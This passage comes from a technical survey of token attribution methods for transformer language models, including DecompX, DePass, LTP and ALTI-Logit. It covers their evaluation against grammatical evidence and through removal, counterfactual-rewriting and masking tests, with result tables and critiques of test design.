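Value Zeroing did better, but neither method accurately predicts the effect of blanking out a token. The experiments cover only models like BERT. Value Zeroing still reduces each contribution to a single non-negative number, and it doesn't explain a particular output. It could replace ALTI in the second stage of ALTI-Logit, but the MLP updates at the last position would remain unassigned.

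Information Flow Routes, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita introduced in 2024, also includes the MLP blocks. It represents the model's computation as a graph and works backwards from the prediction, keeping only the connections that contribute most. The resulting graph shows the route information took as well as where it came from. Like ALTI, the method measures a vector's contribution by how close the vector is to the sum it is part of.

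### Carrying vectors instead of shares

The example with (2, 0) and (0, 2) goes wrong because ALTI reduces each token's part of the vector to a share of one half. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by storing one vector for each input token at every position. These vectors add up to the model's real vector, and each layer processes them separately. If a head reads only the first number, it gets 2 from A's vector and 0 from B's, so all the credit goes to A. If it subtracts the second number from the first, A contributes 2 and B contributes −2.

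The MLP's output is harder to split among tokens because its activation function is nonlinear, so the output for a sum generally differs from the sum of the outputs for its parts. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line from the origin through the point given by the function's actual input and output. If a hidden unit receives 4 and the function turns it into 2, the line has a slope of one half, so a token that supplied 3 of the 4 gets 1.5 of the output. The parts still add up to the real output. Learned biases belong to no token, but the scores would not add up to the model's output without them. DecompX therefore divides them among the tokens in proportion to how strongly each token's vector overlaps with the bias, whether in the same or the opposite direction.

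Modarressi and colleagues developed DecompX for BERT-style classifiers. It carries the vectors through the classification layer as well, so its scores show whether a word counted for or against each class. They report that DecompX consistently did better than ALTI and several gradient methods in removal tests.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same idea to models that generate text, such as Llama. The token scores add up to the logit, so the MLP updates that ALTI-Logit leaves unassigned now go to tokens. DePass differs from DecompX in how it divides the output of a hidden unit. It calculates how much each token supplied to the unit's input and turns these amounts into shares with a softmax. For an input of 2, made up of 3 from token A and −1 from token B, the two rules give:

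| | DecompX | DePass |
|---|---|---|
| Token A (supplied 3) | 150% | 98% |
| Token B (supplied −1) | −50% | 2% |

The softmax keeps all shares between 0 and 1, but it also gives some of the output to tokens that supplied nothing. If one token supplies 2 and a hundred others supply 0, the first gets only about 7% and the others divide the remaining 93%. Both rules give the correct sum, so a correct sum does not establish that the individual scores are correct.

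Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13B with short factual prompts and with sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by six gradient and attention methods. When the input contained only the highest-ranked tokens, the methods were about equal, with the attention methods slightly ahead.

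Carrying vectors can also be used to explain something other than a logit. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a question and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the model's internal vectors. They used DePass to find the input tokens that triggered the classifier, then masked them. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens at the positions where the classifier responds. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% correctly without the false statement and 3.3% with it. Masking raised accuracy with the false statement to 16.0% using TACS and 59.2% using DePass. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. This supports the distinction between positions and tokens, because the classifier may detect a falsehood at a different position from the one where it entered the input.

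DePass and DecompX both keep the attention weights fixed, so the second "Lee" would still get no credit for steering attention.

### Crediting tokens that steer attention

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a method, LTP, that works in the opposite direction from DePass. LTP starts with the target's unembedding column and passes it backwards through the layers, computing a direction at each position. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction at its position.

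LTP gives half of the credit in each attention head to the transformed vectors, a quarter to the queries and a quarter to the keys. A token can therefore receive credit for its effect on the attention weights. AttnLRP divides credit in attention in much the same way, and LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. In Llama and similar models, the MLP multiplies two sets of numbers, one of which gates the other, and LTP gives half of the credit to each.

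To test the method, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded the probability that remained for the right answer. They then did the reverse and kept only the highest-ranked tokens. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading questions | Film reviews |
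|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP came first on all three datasets, by a wide margin on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. DePass did worse than a random ranking on the reviews, perhaps partly because it assigns credit to tokens that contributed nothing, an error that matters more in longer texts.

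Averaged attention did surprisingly well for a method with so many known faults, coming within 2.4 points of LTP on reading questions. The test design probably helped. The ranking left out special tokens on factual prompts and covered only the passage or review on the other two datasets, so the first token in the text could not rank first.

Across six models, LTP had the best score in ten of twelve comparisons. Averaged attention beat it on film reviews with Llama-2-7B, by 31.9 to 26.3, and DePass beat it on factual prompts with Qwen3-4B, by 20.5 to 15.8. The comparisons include neither ALTI-Logit nor AttnLRP, so we don't know whether LTP improves on either. The missing comparison with AttnLRP matters more because LTP is so similar to it.

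A separate set of runs on film reviews gives the best evidence that steering matters. Jantsch and colleagues varied how much of the credit in attention goes to the transformed vectors and how much to queries and keys:

| Credit to transformed vectors | Credit to queries and keys | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 28.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 38.3 |
| 0% | 100% | 6.8 |

The first row uses the assumption behind ALTI-Logit and DePass that only the content a head passes on deserves credit. Dropping this assumption raised the score by about ten points. Content still seems to matter more than queries and keys, since crediting only queries and keys gave by far the worst result.

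All of these tests feed the model zero vectors, which are out-of-distribution. Jantsch and colleagues therefore also compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with one from a different run of the model. On the task with the two names, the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. This supports LTP's scores for heads but doesn't directly test its scores for tokens.

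Unlike DePass scores, LTP scores do not add up exactly to the logit. LTP's softmax step loses about 2.3% of the credit in each layer, and the average gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. But LTP is much faster on long texts, because it needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens, while DePass carries a separate vector for every token through the model. On the reading questions with Llama-3.1-8B, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452, with similar memory use.

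## Comparing attributions with known grammatical evidence

We can compare attribution scores with grammatical evidence. In the Impressionists sentence, a method that ranks "report" first at least agrees with the grammar. In 2023, Ferrando and colleagues evaluated ALTI-Logit this way, using the test that Yin and Neubig designed for contrastive scores. The test uses a rule to find the word that decides between target and foil, such as the verb's subject, and measures how high each method ranks that word.

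### Mean reciprocal rank

The test summarizes the ranks from many sentences in one number:

mean reciprocal rank = average of (1 ÷ rank of the deciding word)

If the deciding word ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. When the deciding word consists of several tokens, only the highest-ranked one counts. Falling from first to second place lowers a sentence's score by 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for falling from ninth to tenth.

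In short sentences, even random scores do well. With n context tokens, one of which decides, random scores average:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ n

This gives a chance score of 0.61 for three tokens, 0.46 for five and 0.29 for ten. A result of 0.5 is therefore worse than chance for three tokens but clearly better for ten.

The measure also puts gradient norm at a disadvantage. If "Impressionists" strongly favours "have", a signed method gives it a negative score and ranks it last. Gradient norm scores are never negative, so the method may rank "Impressionists" above "report", which counts as an error even though the word did influence the model. Ferrando and colleagues rejected an alternative measure that adds up the scores on the deciding word, because it favours gradient norm.

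### Sentences and models

Nine of the test sets come from BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier. They cover five kinds of decision:

| Decision | Example (target / foil) | Word the rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun (2 sets) | Katherine can't help herself / himself | Katherine |
| Passive (1 set) | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner (4 sets) | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this |
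| "Ever" (1 set) | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even |
| Subject and verb (1 set) | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch |

Ferrando and colleagues dropped two other subject-verb sets that Yin and Neubig had used. Many of the sentences in those sets resemble "Many people have", where either "many" or "people" is enough to show that the verb must be plural.

They added four sets of longer subject-verb sentences containing nouns that differ in number from the subject, and a set of sentences like the one about Lee and Evelyn. In that last set, called indirect object identification, the deciding word is the first mention of the name the model should predict.

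The models, all small by current standards, were GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, OPT-125M, and two versions of BLOOM with 560 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

### Results on GPT-2

These are the mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 Small on eight of the fourteen sets. Distance is the average number of tokens between the deciding word and the prediction.

| Set | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random |
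|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 3.2 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.959 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.699 |
| Passive | 3.3 | 0.499 | 0.386 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.409 | 0.381 |
| Determiner next to noun | 1 | 0.646 | 0.737 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.459 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.807 | 0.951 | 0.610 | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.397 |
| "Ever" | 3.2 | 0.417 | 0.445 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.495 | 0.599 |
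| Subject and verb, BLiMP | 3.9 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.363 | 0.488 |
| Subject and verb, most distant | 16.4 | 0.566 | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.222 | 0.249 |
| Two names | 14.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.111 | 0.245 |

Over the nine BLiMP sets, ALTI-Logit averages 0.74 and Logit 0.73, compared with 0.63 for erasure, 0.55 for gradient norm and 0.48 for gradient × input. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that Logit and ALTI-Logit consistently match the grammatical evidence better than erasure and gradient methods do. This is true of the averages, but gradient norm scores highest on two of the sets. Logit scores highest on all four determiner sets, and ALTI-Logit on the other three.

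The results for "ever" may reflect the grammatical rule more than the methods. As Yin and Neubig note, "ever" generally needs a word such as "not" before it. "These trucks have ever slowed" is just as wrong as the version with "even", so "ever" is wrong here because a negative word is missing. A ranking of the words that are present cannot show this. A score below random on this set is therefore weak evidence against ALTI-Logit.

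The passive rule is also incomplete. "Respected" indicates that a person comes next only because "by" introduces whoever does the respecting. A method that always ranked "by" first and "respected" second would score 0.5, close to the scores of ALTI-Logit and erasure. That doesn't explain why gradient norm scores so much higher, and the same gap appears on GPT-2 XL (0.721 to 0.514).

Logit probably does well on determiners because it gives "this" all the credit for whatever comes from its position. ALTI-Logit passes some of that credit back to earlier words such as "Phillip". If the vector at "this" contains information about "Phillip", passing credit back is correct, but it can still lower ALTI-Logit's score here.

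GPT-2 XL shows much the same pattern, with some shifts:

| Set | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner next to noun | 0.539 | 0.655 | 0.326 | 0.255 | 0.465 |
| Determiner, adjective, noun | 0.615 | 0.932 | 0.631 | 0.205 | 0.413 |
| "Ever" | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.820 | 0.594 |
| Subject and verb, BLiMP | 0.945 | 0.873 | 0.576 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
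| Subject and verb, most distant | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.226 |

On GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit now beats random on "ever", but it falls further behind Logit when an adjective separates the determiner from the noun. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers instead of 12, so ALTI multiplies many more matrices and may spread the attribution over more tokens. Over the nine BLiMP sets, Logit scores slightly higher than ALTI-Logit, 0.72 to 0.70.

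Gradient × input scores 0.477 on the BLiMP subject-verb set with GPT-2 XL. Yin and Neubig reported 0.63 for the same method, model and type of sentence, so implementation details seem to matter.

### Corrected labels and newer models

The four longer subject-verb sets had faulty labels. Arras and colleagues found that the 2023 test treated the first subject in the sentence as the deciding word, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "The critics say that the report about the Impressionists", for example, this procedure would pick "critics", and a method that correctly ranked "report" first would score lower. The faulty labels probably also overstate the distances, since the first subject tends to be further from the verb than the correct one.

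Arras and colleagues used a parser to find the subject of the right verb and repeated the test on about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences. They scored only those where the model preferred the correct verb form. ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.60 under the old labels. The 0.566 in the table above is therefore probably too low. The researchers did not rerun erasure, so its corrected score is unknown.

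They also added newer models and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
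| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2, but AttnLRP is far ahead on Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal. Part of the reason may be the special token that marks the start of Llama's input. In the examples they show, ALTI-Logit gives this token a lot of credit, which can push the subject down the ranking. An analyst can't assume that the best method for one family of models is also the best for another.

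A method can rank the subject highly without giving it most of the credit. On GPT-2 Small, ALTI-Logit gives the subject only 34% of all positive credit. LRP with fixed attention weights gives it 37% but ranks it first less reliably.

### Matching words in translation

Ferrando and colleagues also compared logit updates with annotators' judgements about which German word corresponds to which English word in 508 sentence pairs. They gave a translation model the human translation and calculated how much each German position added to the logit of each English word, even where the model would have chosen a different word. They then used these values to pair German words with English ones.

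The alignment error rate measures the disagreement, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for none. Ferrando and colleagues tested a six-layer model trained only on German and English, averaging over five training runs, and M2M, a multilingual model with twelve layers:

| Method | German–English model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Size of transformed vectors | 41.4 | – |
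| Distance from the attention output | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Smoothed gradients | 36.4 | – |
| Logit updates | 26.0 | 27.3 |

Logit updates did clearly better than attention weights, which were almost useless for M2M. But each method's score comes from its best layer, and an analyst without human alignments wouldn't know which layer to pick.

The experiment also tests only part of ALTI-Logit. It uses the logit updates from a single layer and doesn't trace them back through the part of the model that processes the German text, where information from different words has already mixed. It therefore supports splitting the logit among positions but provides no evidence about ALTI's estimates of mixing.

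### Other cues the model may use

All these comparisons primarily measure plausibility, because the rules describe English and the model may reach the right word another way. For example, if GPT-2 relied on the opening "A" in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", a faithful method would rank "A" first and score 0.5 or less. Abbasi and colleagues also assess plausibility by comparing RoBERTa's attribution scores with BLiMP evidence.

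*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models choose the right verb less often when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. This may mean that they rely on shortcuts, such as narrower patterns or surface cues, instead of a general rule of agreement.

Ferrando and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong word, the word that determined the correct choice tended to contribute less to the target's lead over the foil. We would expect this if the model relied on that word, but some drop would be likely even if ALTI-Logit divided the credit badly. Its scores add up to part of the lead, which is negative whenever the model is wrong.

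### A task with a known mechanism

The sentences with two names provide stronger evidence, because researchers had already used interventions to find out how GPT-2 Small handles them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences of the same form as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to". GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 99.3% of them, by an average of 3.56 logits.

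To find the attention heads responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the logits with that head's output for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The right name's lead fell sharply when they did this to any of three heads, and rose sharply when they did it to either of two others.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the three helpful heads do by simulating each one attending fully to a name and checking which tokens its output would favour. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that GPT-2 Small predicts "Evelyn" by copying it from earlier in the sentence, and that an attribution method which gives the first "Evelyn" a high rank reflects both what the model does and what a reader would expect.

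Logit and ALTI-Logit ranked the grammatical evidence first every time, in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Gradient × input scored 0.111 on GPT-2 Small, the score a method would get by always ranking the evidence ninth. Logit updates for individual heads also agreed with the interventions.

This agreement is not fully independent, because Ferrando and colleagues examined heads that the earlier research had already identified. Both techniques also measure what a head adds directly to the logits, so they should agree if the calculations are correct. Logit does as well as ALTI-Logit, so we can't tell from this task whether tracing the mixing of tokens helps.

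The test also leaves out the half of the mechanism that steers attention. Wang and colleagues found four heads that read the second "Lee" and steer the copying heads away from the first one. Replacing their signal made the copying heads attend more to the first "Lee" and less to "Evelyn". GPT-2 Small therefore uses the second "Lee" to steer attention, a role that ALTI-Logit may miss, as the previous section noted.

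Repetition also strongly affects the model's answer. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the right name, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name.

The rule nevertheless accepts only "Evelyn" as the deciding word. A method that gave the second "Lee" the highest score and "Evelyn" the next highest would get 0.5, although the model relies on both. This may be one reason erasure scores only 0.865 on GPT-2 Small and 0.643 on GPT-2 XL, while ALTI-Logit, which doesn't credit the second "Lee" for its effect on attention, gets a perfect score.

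## Testing attributions by changing the highest-ranked tokens

A ranking that agrees with grammar is plausible. To test whether it is also faithful, researchers change the method's highest-ranked tokens and measure the effect on the model's output. If GPT-2 Small relies on "report" to choose "has", removing or replacing "report" should weaken its preference for "has".

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

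The two most common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for evaluating explanations:

comprehensiveness = output(full text) − output(text without the top-ranked tokens)

sufficiency = output(full text) − output(top-ranked tokens alone)

The output is usually the probability of the model's original prediction. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the probability falls a lot when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. Low sufficiency is good because it means the probability stays nearly the same when only those tokens are kept. Researchers usually compute both measures at several cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and average the results.

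Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and either "superb" or "moving" is enough for that rating. Three methods each choose two tokens:

| Method | Top two tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "superb", "moving" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| B | "superb", "film" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
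| C | "the", "film" | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Method B does well on sufficiency because "superb" supports the rating by itself. It does badly on comprehensiveness because "moving" remains after "superb" is removed. Both measures are needed to see that B found real evidence but missed some of it.

Many newer tests are variants of this pair. Jantsch and colleagues used one when they replaced embeddings with zeros to test LTP. Other variants remove tokens one at a time and plot the falling probability. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve to six models. It also uses infidelity, which compares the change predicted from the scores with the actual change, and so tests the size of the scores as well as their order.

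Pramanik and colleagues describe one of their measures as the area under the probability curve when the most relevant tokens are changed first, and they state that higher is better. By that description, lower should be better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall quickly and leaves a small area.

### ALTI's results on BERT

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare ALTI with gradient and attention methods. They tested BERT on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), reviews of businesses (Yelp), and Wikipedia sentences with a hidden verb that the model had to classify as singular or plural. These are some of the results:

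| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDB comp. | IMDB suff. | Verbs comp. | Verbs suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.052 | 0.284 | 0.145 |
| Rollout of raw attention | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |

Across 12 comparisons, including those on Yelp and with two related models on SST-2, ALTI had the best score in 11 and tied in the other. On average it beat this version of integrated gradients by 58% on comprehensiveness and 38% on sufficiency. Its advantage in comprehensiveness was clearest on the longer reviews.

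This result was encouraging for layer-wise methods, because ALTI found tokens the prediction depended on even though its shares don't take the predicted class into account. The experiment does not test ALTI-Logit's signed scores. It also includes no method that removes tokens, which matters because of the first of two objections to removal tests.

### Two objections to removal tests

Testing attributions by removing tokens favours erasure methods. Suppose the test sets one token's embedding to zero and measures the drop in probability. Erasure with zero embeddings scores each token by this same drop, so no other method can beat its top token, even a method that better explains how the model processes the intact text. Erasure is no longer guaranteed the best result when the test removes several tokens at once, because it scores tokens one at a time and can miss redundant ones, but it is likely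 to keep some of its advantage.

Ferrando and colleagues mention this bias, citing a 2022 finding by Zaman and Belinkov. Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly suggests that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit in deletion tests that measure probability. Their deletion test instead measured how often the predicted class changed, and Value Zeroing ranked first on Llama-3.1-8B and second to raw attention on Mistral-7B.

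The other objection, which also applies to erasure itself, is that removing tokens produces out-of-distribution text, so a large drop in probability may reflect the unusual input instead of the loss of important evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much a model's behaviour can differ between damaged and intact text. In its experiment, an added step detects missing tokens and changes the classifier's output only in those cases.

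On a set of questions about medical evidence, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.15 to 0.61 for gradient explanations and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.3 and 58.2 respectively. The experimenters built in this behaviour deliberately, but a model could also respond oddly to missing tokens without anyone intending it.

### Rewriting the tokens instead

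Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to keep the changed text natural. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. During training, the editor saw texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked, together with the correct label, and learned to restore the original. The test then works as follows:

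1. Ask the model under study to classify a text, and rank the tokens with an attribution method.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the model's second choice of label, and let it fill the gaps.
4. If the model still predicts its original label, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The fewer tokens the editor has to change, the better the ranking. For example, changing "superb" does more to turn a positive review into a negative one than changing "the".

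Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh studied one version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned for each classification task and another trained to follow instructions in general. They measured how natural a text was by calculating how unlikely it was under the model. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less likely than 99% of 200 original texts, so about 1% of ordinary texts would also count. The table shows the percentage of SST-2 sentences that crossed this threshold for the instruction-tuned model, averaged over cut-offs from 10% to 50%. The last row gives the range for three editors.

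| What happened to the top tokens | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 77.4 |
| Attention to them blocked | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Replaced with a mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Rewritten by an editor | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 | 1.5–5.2 | 0.7–8.7 |

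Deleting the tokens that gradient norm ranks highest made 20% of sentences out-of-distribution, compared with more than 80% for KernelSHAP and gradient × input. A removal test on this model would therefore compare the methods on sets of sentences with very different out-of-distribution rates. Rewriting instead of deleting lowers these rates and brings them closer together.

None of the ways of changing the tokens made more than 3.4% of SST-2 sentences out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models cope better with damaged text, but they cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language. The fine-tuned model may have become worse at recognizing unusual text, in which case the low percentages would be less reassuring.

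The choice of test also affected which attribution method looked best. Deletion, masking and rewriting ranked the methods similarly with the fine-tuned model, but with the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors gave rankings similar to one another. Some of that similarity is expected, since all three had the same kind of training.

### Which methods needed the fewest changes

The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, where lower is better. Each figure is averaged over the three editors. AG-News is a set of news articles, each on one of four topics.

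| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
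| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

With the fine-tuned model, gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random choice on the two sets of film reviews, while KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did not. With the instruction-tuned model, the gaps shrank to a few points, and no method consistently beat random choice on the AG-News articles.

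Integrated gradients may have done poorly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps from a zero baseline, which is usually too few for an accurate estimate. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, they also scaled the target's and the foil's scores to the same overall size before subtracting, which can change the ranking. The results therefore apply to these versions of the methods.

The 50% limit hides a lot as well. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the editors changed the prediction for about 68% of sentences using gradient norm and 22% using random choice. If each failure counts as 50%, we can work out the average for the successful edits:

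gradient norm: (33.5 − 0.32 × 50) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 26%

random choice: (45.0 − 0.78 × 50) ÷ 0.22 ≈ 27%

Successful edits thus needed about the same number of tokens with either ranking, and nearly all of the difference between the averages in the table comes from how often an edit succeeded. The rankings may still differ in quality, because the sentences that flip with random choice are probably the easiest ones. The results also don't show how many tokens the remaining sentences would have needed.

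Rewriting largely avoids the problem of unnatural text, as far as text probabilities can measure naturalness. It also reduces the built-in advantage of erasure, which came second to gradient norm on the fine-tuned film reviews. But the editor can add evidence as well as remove it. In the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing a comma with "not" sharply lowered the probability of a positive rating. A method that ranked this comma highly could do well in the editor test even if the comma contributed little to the original rating. The editor may also change the model's label without changing the meaning of the text in the intended way.

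All these results come from classification with a model of about two billion parameters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test translation, question answering or longer generated text. Editing long inputs would also take much more computation, because the editor has to generate a new version for each attempt.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Removal tests can also be unfair if they keep more of the text for one method than for another. Huang and Chan found this problem in a test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 as a gentler alternative to removing tokens outright. The test treats each score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding in 80% of random trials and gets a zero vector in the rest. The comprehensiveness version reverses the probabilities, so the same token keeps its embedding in 20% of trials.

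A method that gives high scores to many tokens keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. Their sufficiency scores were 0.132, 0.089 and 0.032 respectively. Higher is better in this version of the test, so random scores did best, probably because they kept more of the text.

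Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power:

adjusted score = score to the power of α, with α chosen so that the adjusted scores average π

Here π is the share of tokens to keep. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 0.89, although they rank the tokens identically. For π = 0.5, the target is 1.5 tokens, so the first method's scores stay as they are. Raising the second method's scores to the power of one half gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, so the two methods now get the same result.

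The outcome of each trial is the distance between the model's predicted distribution for the full text and for the changed one. Dividing by the distance for a completely blank input gives:

comprehensiveness = distance after removing important tokens ÷ distance for the blank input

sufficiency = 1 − (distance when keeping important tokens ÷ distance for the blank input), or zero if this is negative

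Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score. The distance covers the whole predicted distribution, so the test doesn't focus on a target and a foil.

The paper also introduces an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In each layer, it multiplies a token's value vector by the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the attention output, adds up the products, and weights the sum by how well the token's key matches the query. It then sets negative results to zero and adds up the results from the selected layers. With Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds to score a film review, while Value Zeroing took 45.2 seconds.

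Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness across five datasets on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It scored 0.919 on one model, compared with 0.887 for the runner-up, and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.517. The larger lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which comprehensiveness reached values above 2. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 on that model, slightly behind raw attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measures as the comparison, which gave Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods with default settings.

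No method was clearly best on sufficiency. On average, every method beat random scores on it, but mostly when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the wrong tokens highest. On comprehensiveness, random scores did better than several established methods on both models.

In a second version of the test, the model reuses its attention weights from the full text. The output can then change only because tokens lose their content, not because attention shifts. This matches the assumption behind ALTI-Logit, although the comparison doesn't include that method. Again, no method was clearly best on comprehensiveness.

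Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but both objections remain. The test still removes content, which favours methods that also remove it, and inputs with zero vectors in place of words are unnatural, as Huang and Chan acknowledge.

### Masking tokens to correct real errors

Tan and colleagues studied 60 errors that models made in ordinary benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. For each error, they ranked the input tokens by how much each one favoured the wrong output token over a better one. They then masked tokens from the top of the ranking until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

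| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

One prompt was a request for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The gradient method gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both versions of LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

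The objection that this kind of test favours methods that remove tokens is weak here, because none of the three methods removes tokens to compute its scores. The objection about unnatural text still applies, though masking two tokens changes a prompt much less than masking half of it. Unlike the version with fixed weights, AttnLRP gives tokens credit for their effect on attention. The two needed almost the same number of tokens, so this test provides little evidence that the additional credit helps.

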